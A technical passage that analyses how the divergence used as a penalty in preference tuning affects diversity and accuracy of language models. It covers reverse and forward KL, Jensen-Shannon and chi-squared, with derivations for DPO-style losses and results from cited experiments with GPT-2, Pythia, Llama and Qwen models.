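| Penalty | f′(u) | Minority share, β = 0.1 | Minority share, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
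| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 0.0001% | 20% |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0.00003% | 9.6% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | 0.9% | 22% |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 3.5% | 24% |
| Chi-squared | 2(u − 1) | 0 | 33% |

The results at β = 0.1 depend mostly on how f′ behaves near zero, because −βf′(u) measures how strongly the penalty resists a further cut in a response's probability. Under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, this resistance grows only logarithmically as u approaches zero, so u has to become tiny before f′ has changed by 13.86. The resistance grows faster for α = 0.5 (as 1/√u) and forward KL (as 1/u), so f′ changes by that amount while u is still much larger.

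Chi-squared is different because its f′ is finite at zero, where it equals −2. Even if the majority response takes all the probability, f′ differs by only 4 between the two responses. That is less than 13.86, so the minority response gets exactly zero probability, as it does at every β below about 0.35. Wu and colleagues' result includes a condition on f′ for this reason, since the formula for the target would otherwise give a negative probability, which has to be replaced with zero.

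At β = 1, chi-squared leaves the minority the largest share instead of the smallest. The changes in probability are modest, so the curvature of f near u = 1 matters more than its behaviour near zero. At u = 1, chi-squared has twice the curvature of either KL, and Wang and colleagues' version of Jensen-Shannon has half the curvature of either KL. Their version is also twice the usual definition, which has the same effect as doubling β. A ranking of divergences at one value of β may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking at another.

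Comparing forward and reverse KL at two values of β separates the effect of the penalty's strength from the effect of its direction. At β = 0.1, switching from reverse to forward KL raises the minority share from 0.0001% to 3.5%, a factor of about 36,000, but this is still far below the raters' 20%. Keeping reverse KL and raising β to 1 brings the share to 20%. At β = 1, switching to forward KL adds only about four percentage points, which puts the minority share above the raters' share.

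With only two responses, changing the direction of the KL penalty is equivalent to changing its strength. Reverse KL with β = 0.42 has the same target as forward KL with β = 0.1. If an experiment found more variety under forward KL at equal β, increasing β for reverse KL could have had the same effect.

This equivalence no longer holds with three responses. Suppose they are equally likely before tuning and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is chosen separately for each penalty so that the highest-reward response gets 80%. Reverse KL then gives the other two 16.6% and 3.4%, while forward KL gives them 13.0% and 7.0%. Whether the larger share for the lowest-reward response is desirable depends on why its reward was low, since it could be an unpopular opinion or a garbled sentence.

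### Rare responses with high rewards

The behaviour of f′ at large u also determines how far training can promote a response that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 0.1%, and its reward is 1 higher than the reward shared by all other responses. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL target gives this response a probability of 96%, and the forward KL target gives it 90%. The chi-squared target gives it only 0.6%, because the penalty's f′ keeps rising linearly with u.

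If the reward is right, chi-squared gives a good but rare answer too little probability. But an unusually high reward on a rare response can also be an error in the reward model, as in the earlier example where training promoted the worst of three answers. Wu and colleagues cite Huang and others, who add chi-squared to reverse KL and find that this limits such over-optimisation better than reverse KL alone. The combined penalty has f′(u) = log u + 2u − 1. It gives the rare response about 0.5%, and the logarithm keeps it from setting any probability to exactly zero. The combined penalty is a good defence against reward errors, but it preserves disagreement poorly, leaving the minority 0.005% in the 80/20 case at β = 0.1.

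In one respect, forward KL gives the least protection of the three penalties against large increases in a response's probability. Its f′ levels off at zero as u grows, so its resistance to these increases is bounded. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its target can even include responses to which the reference model gives no probability, if their rewards are higher than any the reference model can reach. Reverse KL rules this out because the penalty would be infinite. "Mass-covering" is therefore a poor description of forward KL, although this exact case seldom arises because language models normally give every sequence some probability.

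### What is left of the mode-seeking account

The usual argument for changing the divergence starts from the pictures of Gaussians fitted to a distribution with two peaks. Wang and colleagues argue that reverse KL is mode-seeking, that mode-seeking reduces diversity, and that other divergences should therefore allow a better balance between diversity and reward. They also cite a finding that models trained with a reverse KL penalty express a limited range of political views.

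The derivations partly support the recommendation, but not the reason given for it. In the 80/20 case, the reference model has two equal peaks and the reverse KL target has almost all its probability on one of them, so even a perfectly flexible model would end up with one peak. The narrowing comes from dividing the reward gap by a small β.

A forward KL penalty is also not equivalent to a forward KL fit, which GX-Chen and colleagues prove by contradiction. If training followed the gradient of a forward KL fit to some fixed distribution h, then h(y) would have to be a weighted sum of π_ref(y) and π(y), with a reward-dependent weight on π(y). But then h would change whenever the policy did, so it could not be fixed, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

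GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the target distribution can have one peak or several under either direction of KL. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, two peaks had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model favoured the lower-reward peak by a factor of about 6.7. Under reverse KL, the two peaks are equally likely only at β = 0.132. The target favours the lower-reward peak above that value and the higher-reward peak below it. The higher-reward peak is less than twice as likely as the other at β = 0.1, but about 10 billion times as likely at β = 0.01. Under forward KL, some settings also kept both peaks and others concentrated on one.

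Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL matters. In the October 2025 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues concluded that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. In their more careful abstract for the 2026 conference, they say that the regulariser helps determine the shape of the target and that both directions tend to concentrate it under common settings. By contrast, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the divergence a neglected key to preventing the loss of diversity.

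The later wording fits the 80/20 case better. At β = 0.1, neither target is close to the population's split, so a user who asks once will almost certainly get the majority's answer under either. But someone who draws 1,000 responses should expect about 35 minority answers under forward KL and none under reverse KL. The direction of the KL therefore matters most when β is small and someone samples many times, for instance to search for an unusual solution to a problem. Forward KL still underrepresents the minority, giving its answer 3.5% of the time when it makes up 20% of the population.

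A target can also be more varied than the model that training produces. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, so the target keeps the original model's odds between the two. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary KL-penalised runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. Unless the original model almost never answered 2, those runs lost variety that the target keeps.

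## Does another divergence give more varied output in direct preference optimization?

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs and never samples from the policy during training. The effect of another divergence on variety therefore depends on both the target distribution and how well those pairs constrain the policy. The main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who extended DPO to other divergences in a method called f-DPO. They found that forward KL gave more varied output but much lower accuracy.

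### Removing the normalising constant

Under reverse KL, the reward is β log u(y) + β log Z, where u(y) is again π(y)/π_ref(y). Ordinary DPO works because the β log Z term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

Other divergences lack this logarithm. If the target had a multiplying constant Z, the forward KL reward would be −β/(Z·u(y)). The difference between two such rewards would still depend on Z, which can't be computed because it is a sum over every possible response.

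Wang and colleagues get around this with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to constraints that are inequalities. Besides the multiplier λ, which again keeps the probabilities summing to one, each response gets a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0, because no probability may be negative. At the optimum,

r(y) = β f′(u(y)) + λ − μ(y).

λ is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels just as log Z did. μ(y) differs between responses and would not cancel. However, the conditions also require μ(y)·π(y) = 0, so μ(y) can be positive only where the policy gives a response exactly zero probability. If f′ has no finite value at u = 0, the optimum gives every response some probability and every μ(y) is zero. The loss for a pair is then

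−log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ),

where w marks the preferred response and l the rejected one. With f′(u) = log u + 1 this is ordinary DPO. Forward KL replaces the logarithm with −1/u.

With chi-squared at β = 0.1, no policy can make the formula return the 80/20 disagreement, because f′ is finite at zero. The chi-squared target gives the majority response all the probability, so u is 2 for that response and 0 for the other. Putting these values into the loss gives a reward gap of 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, which corresponds to a 60/40 split among raters. Total variation also fails, because its f′ takes only two values, so the formula can recover which response gained probability but not the size of the reward gap.

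The exact requirement is slightly looser than the one Wang and colleagues proved. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a smooth f whose slope has a limit at zero, the method works if and only if that limit is minus infinity. The function doesn't have to be convex.

### What Wang and colleagues found

In their smaller experiment, they trained GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write positive film reviews using the IMDB dataset. At β = 0.1, reverse KL gave the lowest entropy and forward KL the highest, with Jensen-Shannon in between. f-DPO also achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence from the reference model.

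The more informative experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, and HH, Anthropic's dataset of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues drew 25 responses to each test prompt. In the table, distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct. A higher distinct-2 or a lower self-BLEU means more varied responses.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
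|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

The diversity columns match what we would expect from the target distributions. Under reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon, the marginal penalty for lowering a response's probability grows only logarithmically as that probability falls, and the two give almost the same results. The penalty grows faster under the α-divergences and forward KL, which give more varied output.

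Raising the sampling temperature above 1 flattens the model's distribution and requires no retraining. Increasing it from 1, the value used in the table, to 1.4 took the reverse KL model's self-BLEU from 0.880 to 0.798 and its distinct-2 from 0.151 to 0.657. Both changes are larger than those from switching to forward KL at a temperature of 1. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that high temperatures can produce nonsense, but switching to forward KL also had a drawback. At temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, Jensen-Shannon's self-BLEU was slightly worse than reverse KL's, so its small advantage in the table may be noise.

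### How much of the added variety is useful?

Wang and colleagues do not define accuracy. In the public DPO code they adapted, it is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward, β f′(u). If they used the same definition, guessing would score 50%, which puts reverse KL 17 points above guessing and forward KL 4 points above.

All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the test used 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by a single pair. Forward KL's accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the model trained with it may have learned nothing that carries over to new pairs. The 13-point gap between forward and reverse KL is too large to be noise.

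According to the derivation of f-DPO, greater diversity need not lower accuracy, although this gap is usually described as a trade-off between the two. At the exact optimum, β f′(u) equals the true reward plus a constant, whichever divergence is used. Every model in the table would then rank the test pairs the same way and have the same accuracy. The forward KL model scored lower because it learned less from the training pairs, or because what it learned did not generalise.

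That makes the entropy column harder to interpret. A model that has learned little stays close to its reference model and keeps most of that model's variety, including the answers that raters disliked. Stopping an ordinary DPO run early could have a similar effect. To show that the divergence itself helps, one would have to compare models of equal accuracy. For example, one could adjust β or the length of the reverse KL run until it also scored 61.72%, then check whether its entropy was below the 12.90 of α = 0.5. The HH table has only one row for each divergence, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

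Forward KL showed no advantage in quality either when Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Jensen-Shannon's answers beat those from reverse KL and the α-divergence, and the α-divergence's answers slightly beat forward KL's. Jensen-Shannon, the best divergence for quality, added almost no variety.

A sample answer also raises doubts about what the diversity scores measure. When asked about the central dogma of molecular biology, the Jensen-Shannon model repeated the same sentence about ribosomes over and over, and its answer still beat the PPO model's. Distinct-2 counts repetition within a response as well as between responses, so a model can improve its score just by repeating itself less within each response, which is useful but isn't what people mean by more varied stories or opinions.

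Later work has often repeated the result as settled. *Diverse Preference Optimization* summarises it as a trade-off between accuracy and diversity, but pursues diversity by choosing different training pairs rather than changing the divergence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends forward KL for creative writing and brainstorming, and Jensen-Shannon when reverse KL is too conservative, but gives no data for either recommendation. Its α scale is also the reverse of Wang and colleagues', with forward KL at 0, so anyone combining its advice with their table could choose an α at the wrong end of the scale.

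### Why forward KL is hard to train on pairs

Small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long response. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 5%, the ratio u falls to 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. Reverse KL uses log u, which is about −10, while forward KL uses −1/u, which is about −28,500.

Now suppose that the preferred response has lost 5% of its probability per token and the rejected one 4.9%, so the model ranks the pair wrongly by a very small margin. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL loss is 0.70, close to the 0.69 of a model with no preference, while the forward KL loss is about 541. If the two percentages were swapped, the forward KL loss would be practically zero and the pair would have no further effect on training. Capping the size of each update prevents the worst damage, but one such pair can still outweigh all the others in its batch.

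Forward KL also limits how much the reward gap grows when the preferred response becomes more likely. Once u_w exceeds 1, −1/u_w lies between −1 and 0, so further increases in u_w can add at most β to the gap. At β = 0.1, that would raise a predicted preference of 50% to at most 52.5%. Nearly all of the fit therefore has to come from making the rejected response less likely.

Other experiments had the same scaling problem. Wang and colleagues found that PPO became unstable when they put the forward KL penalty into the reward, because it grew much faster than the reverse KL penalty. Pipano and colleagues had to limit the 1/u factor in their SquaredPO loss, which uses f′(u) = (log u)/u, to stop it overflowing. Bad scaling may therefore explain part of forward KL's low accuracy on HH. If so, a better optimiser could recover some of the accuracy, though it might also reduce the variety.

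### One label per pair

Preference datasets often record a single choice for each pair. If A was chosen over B, the likelihood of that label keeps rising as the reward gap grows, and reaches 1 only when the gap is infinite. In f-DPO the gap can become infinite because f′ goes to minus infinity as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. The derivation requires this property, so for any β and every divergence that f-DPO allows, the loss on such a pair approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero.

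*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) credits the work on identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to DPO, with the argument that DPO overfits the preference pairs and the KL term stops having an effect when preferences are deterministic or nearly so. Real preferences are seldom that clear, and *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) objects that DPO-style methods treat each label as certain even when human judgments vary. A response that 45% of raters would have chosen can therefore be treated the same as one that everybody rejects. In practice, short training runs and conflicting labels on similar prompts, rather than the divergence penalty, keep the log-probability gaps between chosen and rejected responses finite.

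IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which pulls the gap towards a fixed value instead of letting it grow:

( β log u_w − β log u_l − 1/2 )².

At β = 0.1, IPO raises the odds of the preferred response by a factor of e^5, about 148, and then stops. At β = 1, the factor is only 1.6. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, cites a synthetic experiment with a simple choice between options, where DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO restores the effect of β while keeping reverse KL as the divergence.

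### Responses outside the data

Even a finite gap leaves most of the policy unconstrained. In DPO, ratios of u_w = 2 and u_l = 0.5 give the same loss as ratios of 0.02 and 0.005. In the second case, both responses have lost at least 98% of their probability, and the loss does not constrain which other responses gain it. *Preference as Reward* makes the same criticism of IPO, whose loss controls the ratio between two responses but not how far either moves from the reference model.

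Pipano and colleagues prove that, for f-DPO in general, the loss is the same whether the original penalty covers every possible response or only the responses in the dataset. With the narrower penalty, the best policy can give zero probability to responses outside the dataset. The loss alone therefore can't ensure that a model keeps the reference model's responses outside the dataset, which include most of the variety one might hope to preserve. Whether it keeps them depends on how the network generalises from the training pairs.

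Both probabilities often fall and keep falling. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Among the preferred summaries whose probability fell in DPO's first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%.

Pipano and colleagues link the improvement to the point where f reaches its minimum. They call f displacement-resistant if that point is at u = 1 or above. SquaredPO's f meets this condition, but the usual reverse KL function, u log u, does not. However, u log u − u + 1 also meets it and gives exactly the DPO loss, because the extra terms only add a constant to f′, so the condition can't explain why SquaredPO and DPO behave differently. Their other, more convincing explanation is that SquaredPO in effect multiplies β by 1/u, so the penalty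 gets stronger as a response becomes less likely. Their experiments did not measure diversity, and the probability that moves away from the training summaries could spread over many alternatives or concentrate on a few.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) derived a DPO-style loss from the combination of chi-squared and reverse KL described earlier as a defence against reward errors. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO by replacing log u with u + log u. The log u term is needed only to meet f-DPO's condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that its weight can be much smaller than the chi-squared term's without weakening their guarantee.

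The extra u limits how much training can raise a response's probability. If rewards span a range R, no response can become more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under reverse KL, the limit is about e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 times with the extra u and about 22,000 times under reverse KL.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference model gives a safe response half the time, a good one and a bad one 5% of the time each, and a worthless one 40% of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the good one and 0 for the others. A small dataset may contain neither of the rare responses, so the fitted reward can easily swap their values. At β = 0.1, the reverse KL target for this mistaken reward gives the bad response 94% of the time. The chi-squared version gives it 26% of the time and the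 safe response 72%.

Chi-squared preference optimization has a formal guarantee on how many comparisons it needs to get within ε of another policy's reward. The number is proportional to coverage/ε², where coverage is the average of the other policy's ratio u over its own responses. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one half has a coverage of 2, and if the reference probability is one in a thousand, the coverage is 1,000. The number DPO needs depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The chi-squared guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can express the target, and its constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

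Experiments support the claim about over-optimisation. In the table, GPT-4-family judges compare summaries from each trained model with a baseline. The Pythia results are from Huang and colleagues, and the Llama results are from Pipano and colleagues.

| Model and β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
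| | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| Pythia 1B, 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, 0.01 | 1 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| | 2 | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| | 4 | 48.3% | 34.7% |

The advantage appears when training runs too long or β is too small. After one pass with standard settings, the two methods are about equal. At the same β, some of the advantage also comes from a stronger penalty, since Huang and colleagues found that their model stayed much closer to the reference model than the DPO model did.

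None of this keeps an unpopular response from losing probability. The chi-squared term limits only increases, which leaves the logarithm to limit decreases, as in reverse KL. Huang and colleagues' bounds allow either target to cut a response's probability by a factor of roughly e^(R/β). This is why a combined penalty left the 20% minority with almost no probability in the earlier example.

The limit on increases forces some spread when a prompt has many possible answers. If the reference model gives no single story more than 1% of the time, the target at R = 1 and β = 0.1 can give no single story more than 11% of the time. But the stories could all be rewordings of the same plot. Huang and colleagues measured win rates and distance from the reference model, but they did not measure diversity.

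### f-PO and larger models

The similarly named *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) varies the divergence between the policy and the target distribution but keeps the reverse KL penalty that defines the target. All versions of f-PO therefore have the same optimal policy, and their diversity can differ only if training is imperfect or the network can't represent the target.

Inconsistent names for the divergences add to the confusion. DPO uses a reverse KL penalty to define its target, but *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), a paper on image generators, describes DPO as minimising a forward KL from the target to the policy. Han and colleagues recover the DPO loss from the same function, −log u, but call it reverse KL because they write the two distributions in the opposite order. So a claim that "forward KL beats DPO" can refer to a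 different penalty, or to the same penalty with a different way of fitting the target.

f-PO also deals with infinite reward gaps. It treats the preferred response as the winner with probability 1 − ε instead of 1. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the best reward gap is ln 99, or about 4.6.

Han and colleagues tested several divergences on Pythia 2.8B with the HH data. An α-divergence with α = 0.1, close to the mode-seeking end of the range, did best. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the supervised fine-tuned model 80.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO, although the DPO figure comes from an earlier paper. A mode-seeking fit may well produce better single answers because it avoids responses that are unlikely under the target.

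The gain was smaller on a newer model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, f-PO won 45.3% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, and DPO won 40.3%. But this version of f-PO took its reward formula from SimPO, a method that uses no reference model, and SimPO alone won 44.7%. The choice of divergence thus accounts for at most 0.6 points of f-PO's five-point lead over DPO. Han and colleagues, like Pipano and colleagues on the same model, scored the quality of answers but did not measure how much repeated answers to the same prompt differed.

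## Does another divergence give more varied output in online reinforcement learning?

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples. A response it has almost stopped giving will seldom appear in a batch, so a penalty computed from that batch can do little to bring it back. Results therefore depend on where the samples come from as well as on the divergence. The trained model kept more of its old abilities when researchers computed forward KL or Jensen-Shannon on samples from the reference model. But forward KL did worse than reverse KL when they computed it on the trained model's own samples.

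### Estimating the penalty from samples

To estimate reverse KL, the trainer only has to run the reference model over the policy's own responses and take the log ratio of the two probabilities. For forward KL, it can either generate responses from the reference model or reuse the policy's samples with importance weights, which correct for sampling from the wrong distribution:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E_{y∼π}[w(y) log w(y)], with w(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y).

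The formula is exact, but small batches give poor estimates. In the earlier three-response example, the policy gives response C 1% of the time and the reference model gives it 20% of the time, so C has a weight of 20 and contributes 59.9 whenever it appears. The true value is 0.67, but 85% of 16-response batches contain no C, and their estimates average 0.07. Batches with one C give estimates that average about 3.8.

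For reverse KL, most trainers use one of three estimators from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, which Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, analyse:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = (log w)²/2
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

| Response | Chance under the policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| B | 9% | −1.20 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| C | 1% | −3.00 | 4.49 | 16.00 |
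| Average | | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true reverse KL of 0.39. Many frameworks use k3 because it is never negative and is less noisy when the two models are close. Here the models are far apart, and k3 has nearly seven times the variance of k1, almost entirely because of C.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A policy-gradient method multiplies ∇log π(y), the direction that makes a sampled response y more likely, by a weight such as the reward. The trainer can subtract an estimate of the penalty from the reward as a fixed number, or add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Two estimators with the same average can then push the model in different directions.

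The exact gradient of reverse KL is E_π[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π], which is what k1 gives in the reward and k2 gives in the loss. Differentiating k1 in the loss leaves only ∇log π, which averages to zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. For k3 in the loss, Yao and colleagues derive the gradient (1 − w)∇log π. Averaged over fresh samples from the policy, this is

E_π[(1 − w)∇log π] = −E_{π_ref}[∇log π] = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π),

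the gradient of forward KL. A trainer with k3 in its loss therefore reports reverse KL but, for each next token, follows the gradient of forward KL. The text before that token still comes from the policy, so the penalty can't restore openings that the policy no longer writes.

If each of the three responses has its own adjustable score, the reverse KL gradient pushes C's score up by 0.034 and the forward KL gradient pushes it up by 0.19. But with k3, nearly all of the stronger push comes from the 1% of samples that contain C.

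Putting the penalty in the reward works for reverse KL but not for forward KL. If the trainer subtracts β·w log w as a fixed number, C loses 59.9β of reward each time it appears, so the policy produces it even less often. Under the correct forward KL gradient, each response instead receives a reward proportional to w.

Long responses add another complication, because an early token affects every later one. Suppose the first word of an answer is as likely under the policy as under the reference model, but leads into 50 tokens with a log ratio of 0.1 each. A loss that differentiates each token's penalty separately ignores the first word's effect on the later penalties. Yao and colleagues show that in the exact gradient, the sum of those log ratios, 5.0, counts against the first word. Their method, FRPO, includes this effect by adding up the log ratios from each token to the end of the response.

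Yao and colleagues built FRPO on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm for verifiable rewards. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the KL penalty is subtracted from the rewards before this normalisation and every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. The model then trains on those differences at full strength, however small β is. All three of the models they tested collapsed when the penalty was subtracted before the normalisation. FRPO adds it afterwards.

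The normalisation also changes how much a given β constrains the model. With rewards of 0 and 1, it multiplies the weight of the reward by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This factor is 2 when p is 50% and about 7 when p is 2% or 98%, so the same β constrains the model less on very hard and very easy prompts.

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems. They measured pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. The table shows their average results over six benchmarks.

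| Model | No KL penalty | Reverse KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

Both penalties are nominally reverse KL, but they enter the gradient differently, which makes a difference of almost 11 points for the largest model. If an experiment changes both the divergence and its implementation, a gap of that size could therefore come from the implementation alone.

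### Fitting an explicit target

The early comparison of divergences in online training comes from Go and colleagues, whose method, f-DPG, brings the policy closer to a target distribution p that the developer writes down. For any f-divergence, the gradient is

∇D_f(π, p) = E_{y∼π}[f′(π(y)/p(y)) ∇log π(y)].

Training therefore works like ordinary reinforcement learning with −f′(π/p) as the reward. It needs only samples from the policy, which are also used to estimate p's normalising constant. Different divergences give very different rewards when the policy is far from the target. The table omits a constant from the reverse KL reward because it doesn't change the expected gradient.

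| Divergence | Reward if π is 100 times too low | Reward if π is 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 100 | 0.01 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL gives very large rewards to a few rare samples, which makes training noisy. Reverse KL heavily penalizes text that is unlikely under the target distribution. Jensen-Shannon avoids both extremes.

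Go and colleagues tested these four divergences on 13 tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. When the target favoured positive sentiment, training with reverse KL produced the most positive text but the lowest entropy, and it lowered only the reverse KL from the target. Training with any of the other three lowered all four divergences, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall. When the target required a particular word, such as "amazing" or the much rarer "Wikileaks", forward KL did worst, even when measured by forward KL. Reverse KL again tended to give lower entropy, but the generated sentences were not significantly less diverse.

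No divergence was best in every case. Reverse KL was best at balancing genders in generated biographies, where the goal was to match a chosen mix of categories. Total variation did poorly when the model started close to its target, because its reward then jumps between −0.5 and 0.5. Jensen-Shannon was always among the best compromises between alignment and entropy, so Go and colleagues recommend it as a default.

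They also ran a test in which the network could represent the target exactly. Reverse KL lost entropy early in training but then recovered and covered the rest of the distribution, so its loss of variety was partly temporary. Forward KL still lagged, and its main weakness here was therefore estimation, although larger batches reduced its noise without closing the gap.

The f-DPG experiments show how well a model fits a fixed target under each divergence. In preference training, changing the penalty also changes the target, so their results aren't enough to predict the full effect of a new penalty.

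### Rehearsing the reference model's answers

Li and colleagues make the strongest case for changing the divergence. In their method, DPH-RL, the reference model attempts each training prompt eight times. Prompts it usually solves go into a mastered set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The policy then trains on the reward with no divergence penalty for exploration prompts, and only on the divergence for mastered prompts. The divergence is computed from correct answers that the reference model gave before training.

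With forward KL, the second part amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own old answers. Li and colleagues call this a rehearsal mechanism because it keeps training the model to do what it already could.

Li and colleagues' most direct test of diversity used a model built to answer questions by writing database queries in SQL. It could answer in five styles, each recognisable from its opening words. After training, they sampled 32 answers per question. With a reverse KL penalty, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mix. If the five styles were equally accurate, the reverse KL target would have kept them all in their original proportions, so the loss of variety would have come from training, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

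In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of database questions, then tested it on BIRD, Spider (another database benchmark) and mathematics. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem. All figures are percentages.

| Penalty | BIRD, single answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
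| None (GRPO) | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, α = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD itself, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well. Forward KL does better on Spider and mathematics, where the reverse KL model lost many abilities it had before training.

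However, the reverse KL run differs from the others in its penalty data as well as its divergence. It applied the penalty to the policy's own answers on exploration prompts, while DPH-RL applied it to the reference model's correct answers on mastered prompts. The α = 0.2 run helps to separate the two changes because it uses DPH-RL with a divergence fairly close to reverse KL. In mathematics, it closes about three quarters of the gap between reverse and forward KL, so most of that gap probably comes from rehearsing the reference model's correct answers. It closes none of the gap on Spider, where scores rise as α approaches forward KL.

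The runs also differ in penalty strength. The Jensen-Shannon run in the table used a coefficient of 0.2, but Li and colleagues used 0.01 for reverse KL. With reverse KL values above 0.02, the model learned the training task less well than it did with a method that has no penalty. When Jensen-Shannon also used 0.01, it scored 68.1% on BIRD and 80.8% on Spider, no better overall than reverse KL. The same coefficient can constrain a model differently under different divergences, but Jensen-Shannon's advantage clearly depends on a sufficiently strong penalty.

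The amount of rehearsal also affects accuracy. When Li and colleagues used every prompt for both rehearsal and exploration, Jensen-Shannon reached 76.6% on BIRD and 90.3% on Spider with 16 attempts, but its single-answer accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4%. A stricter version rehearsed only the 8% of prompts that the reference model had solved in all eight attempts. It kept single-answer accuracy at 61.4% and scored 73.5% on BIRD and 87.2% on Spider with 16 attempts.

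Training on mathematics gave smaller differences. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average pass@k over seven benchmarks was 67.7% with no penalty, 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen-Shannon. Reverse KL did not lower the average here, though it had lowered Llama's from 51.8% to 49.6%.

### Experiments that favour reverse KL

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL within FRPO on their smallest model. With the k3 form of each, reverse KL scored higher on five of six mathematics benchmarks and averaged 52.4% on pass@16, against 47.8% for forward KL. They suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

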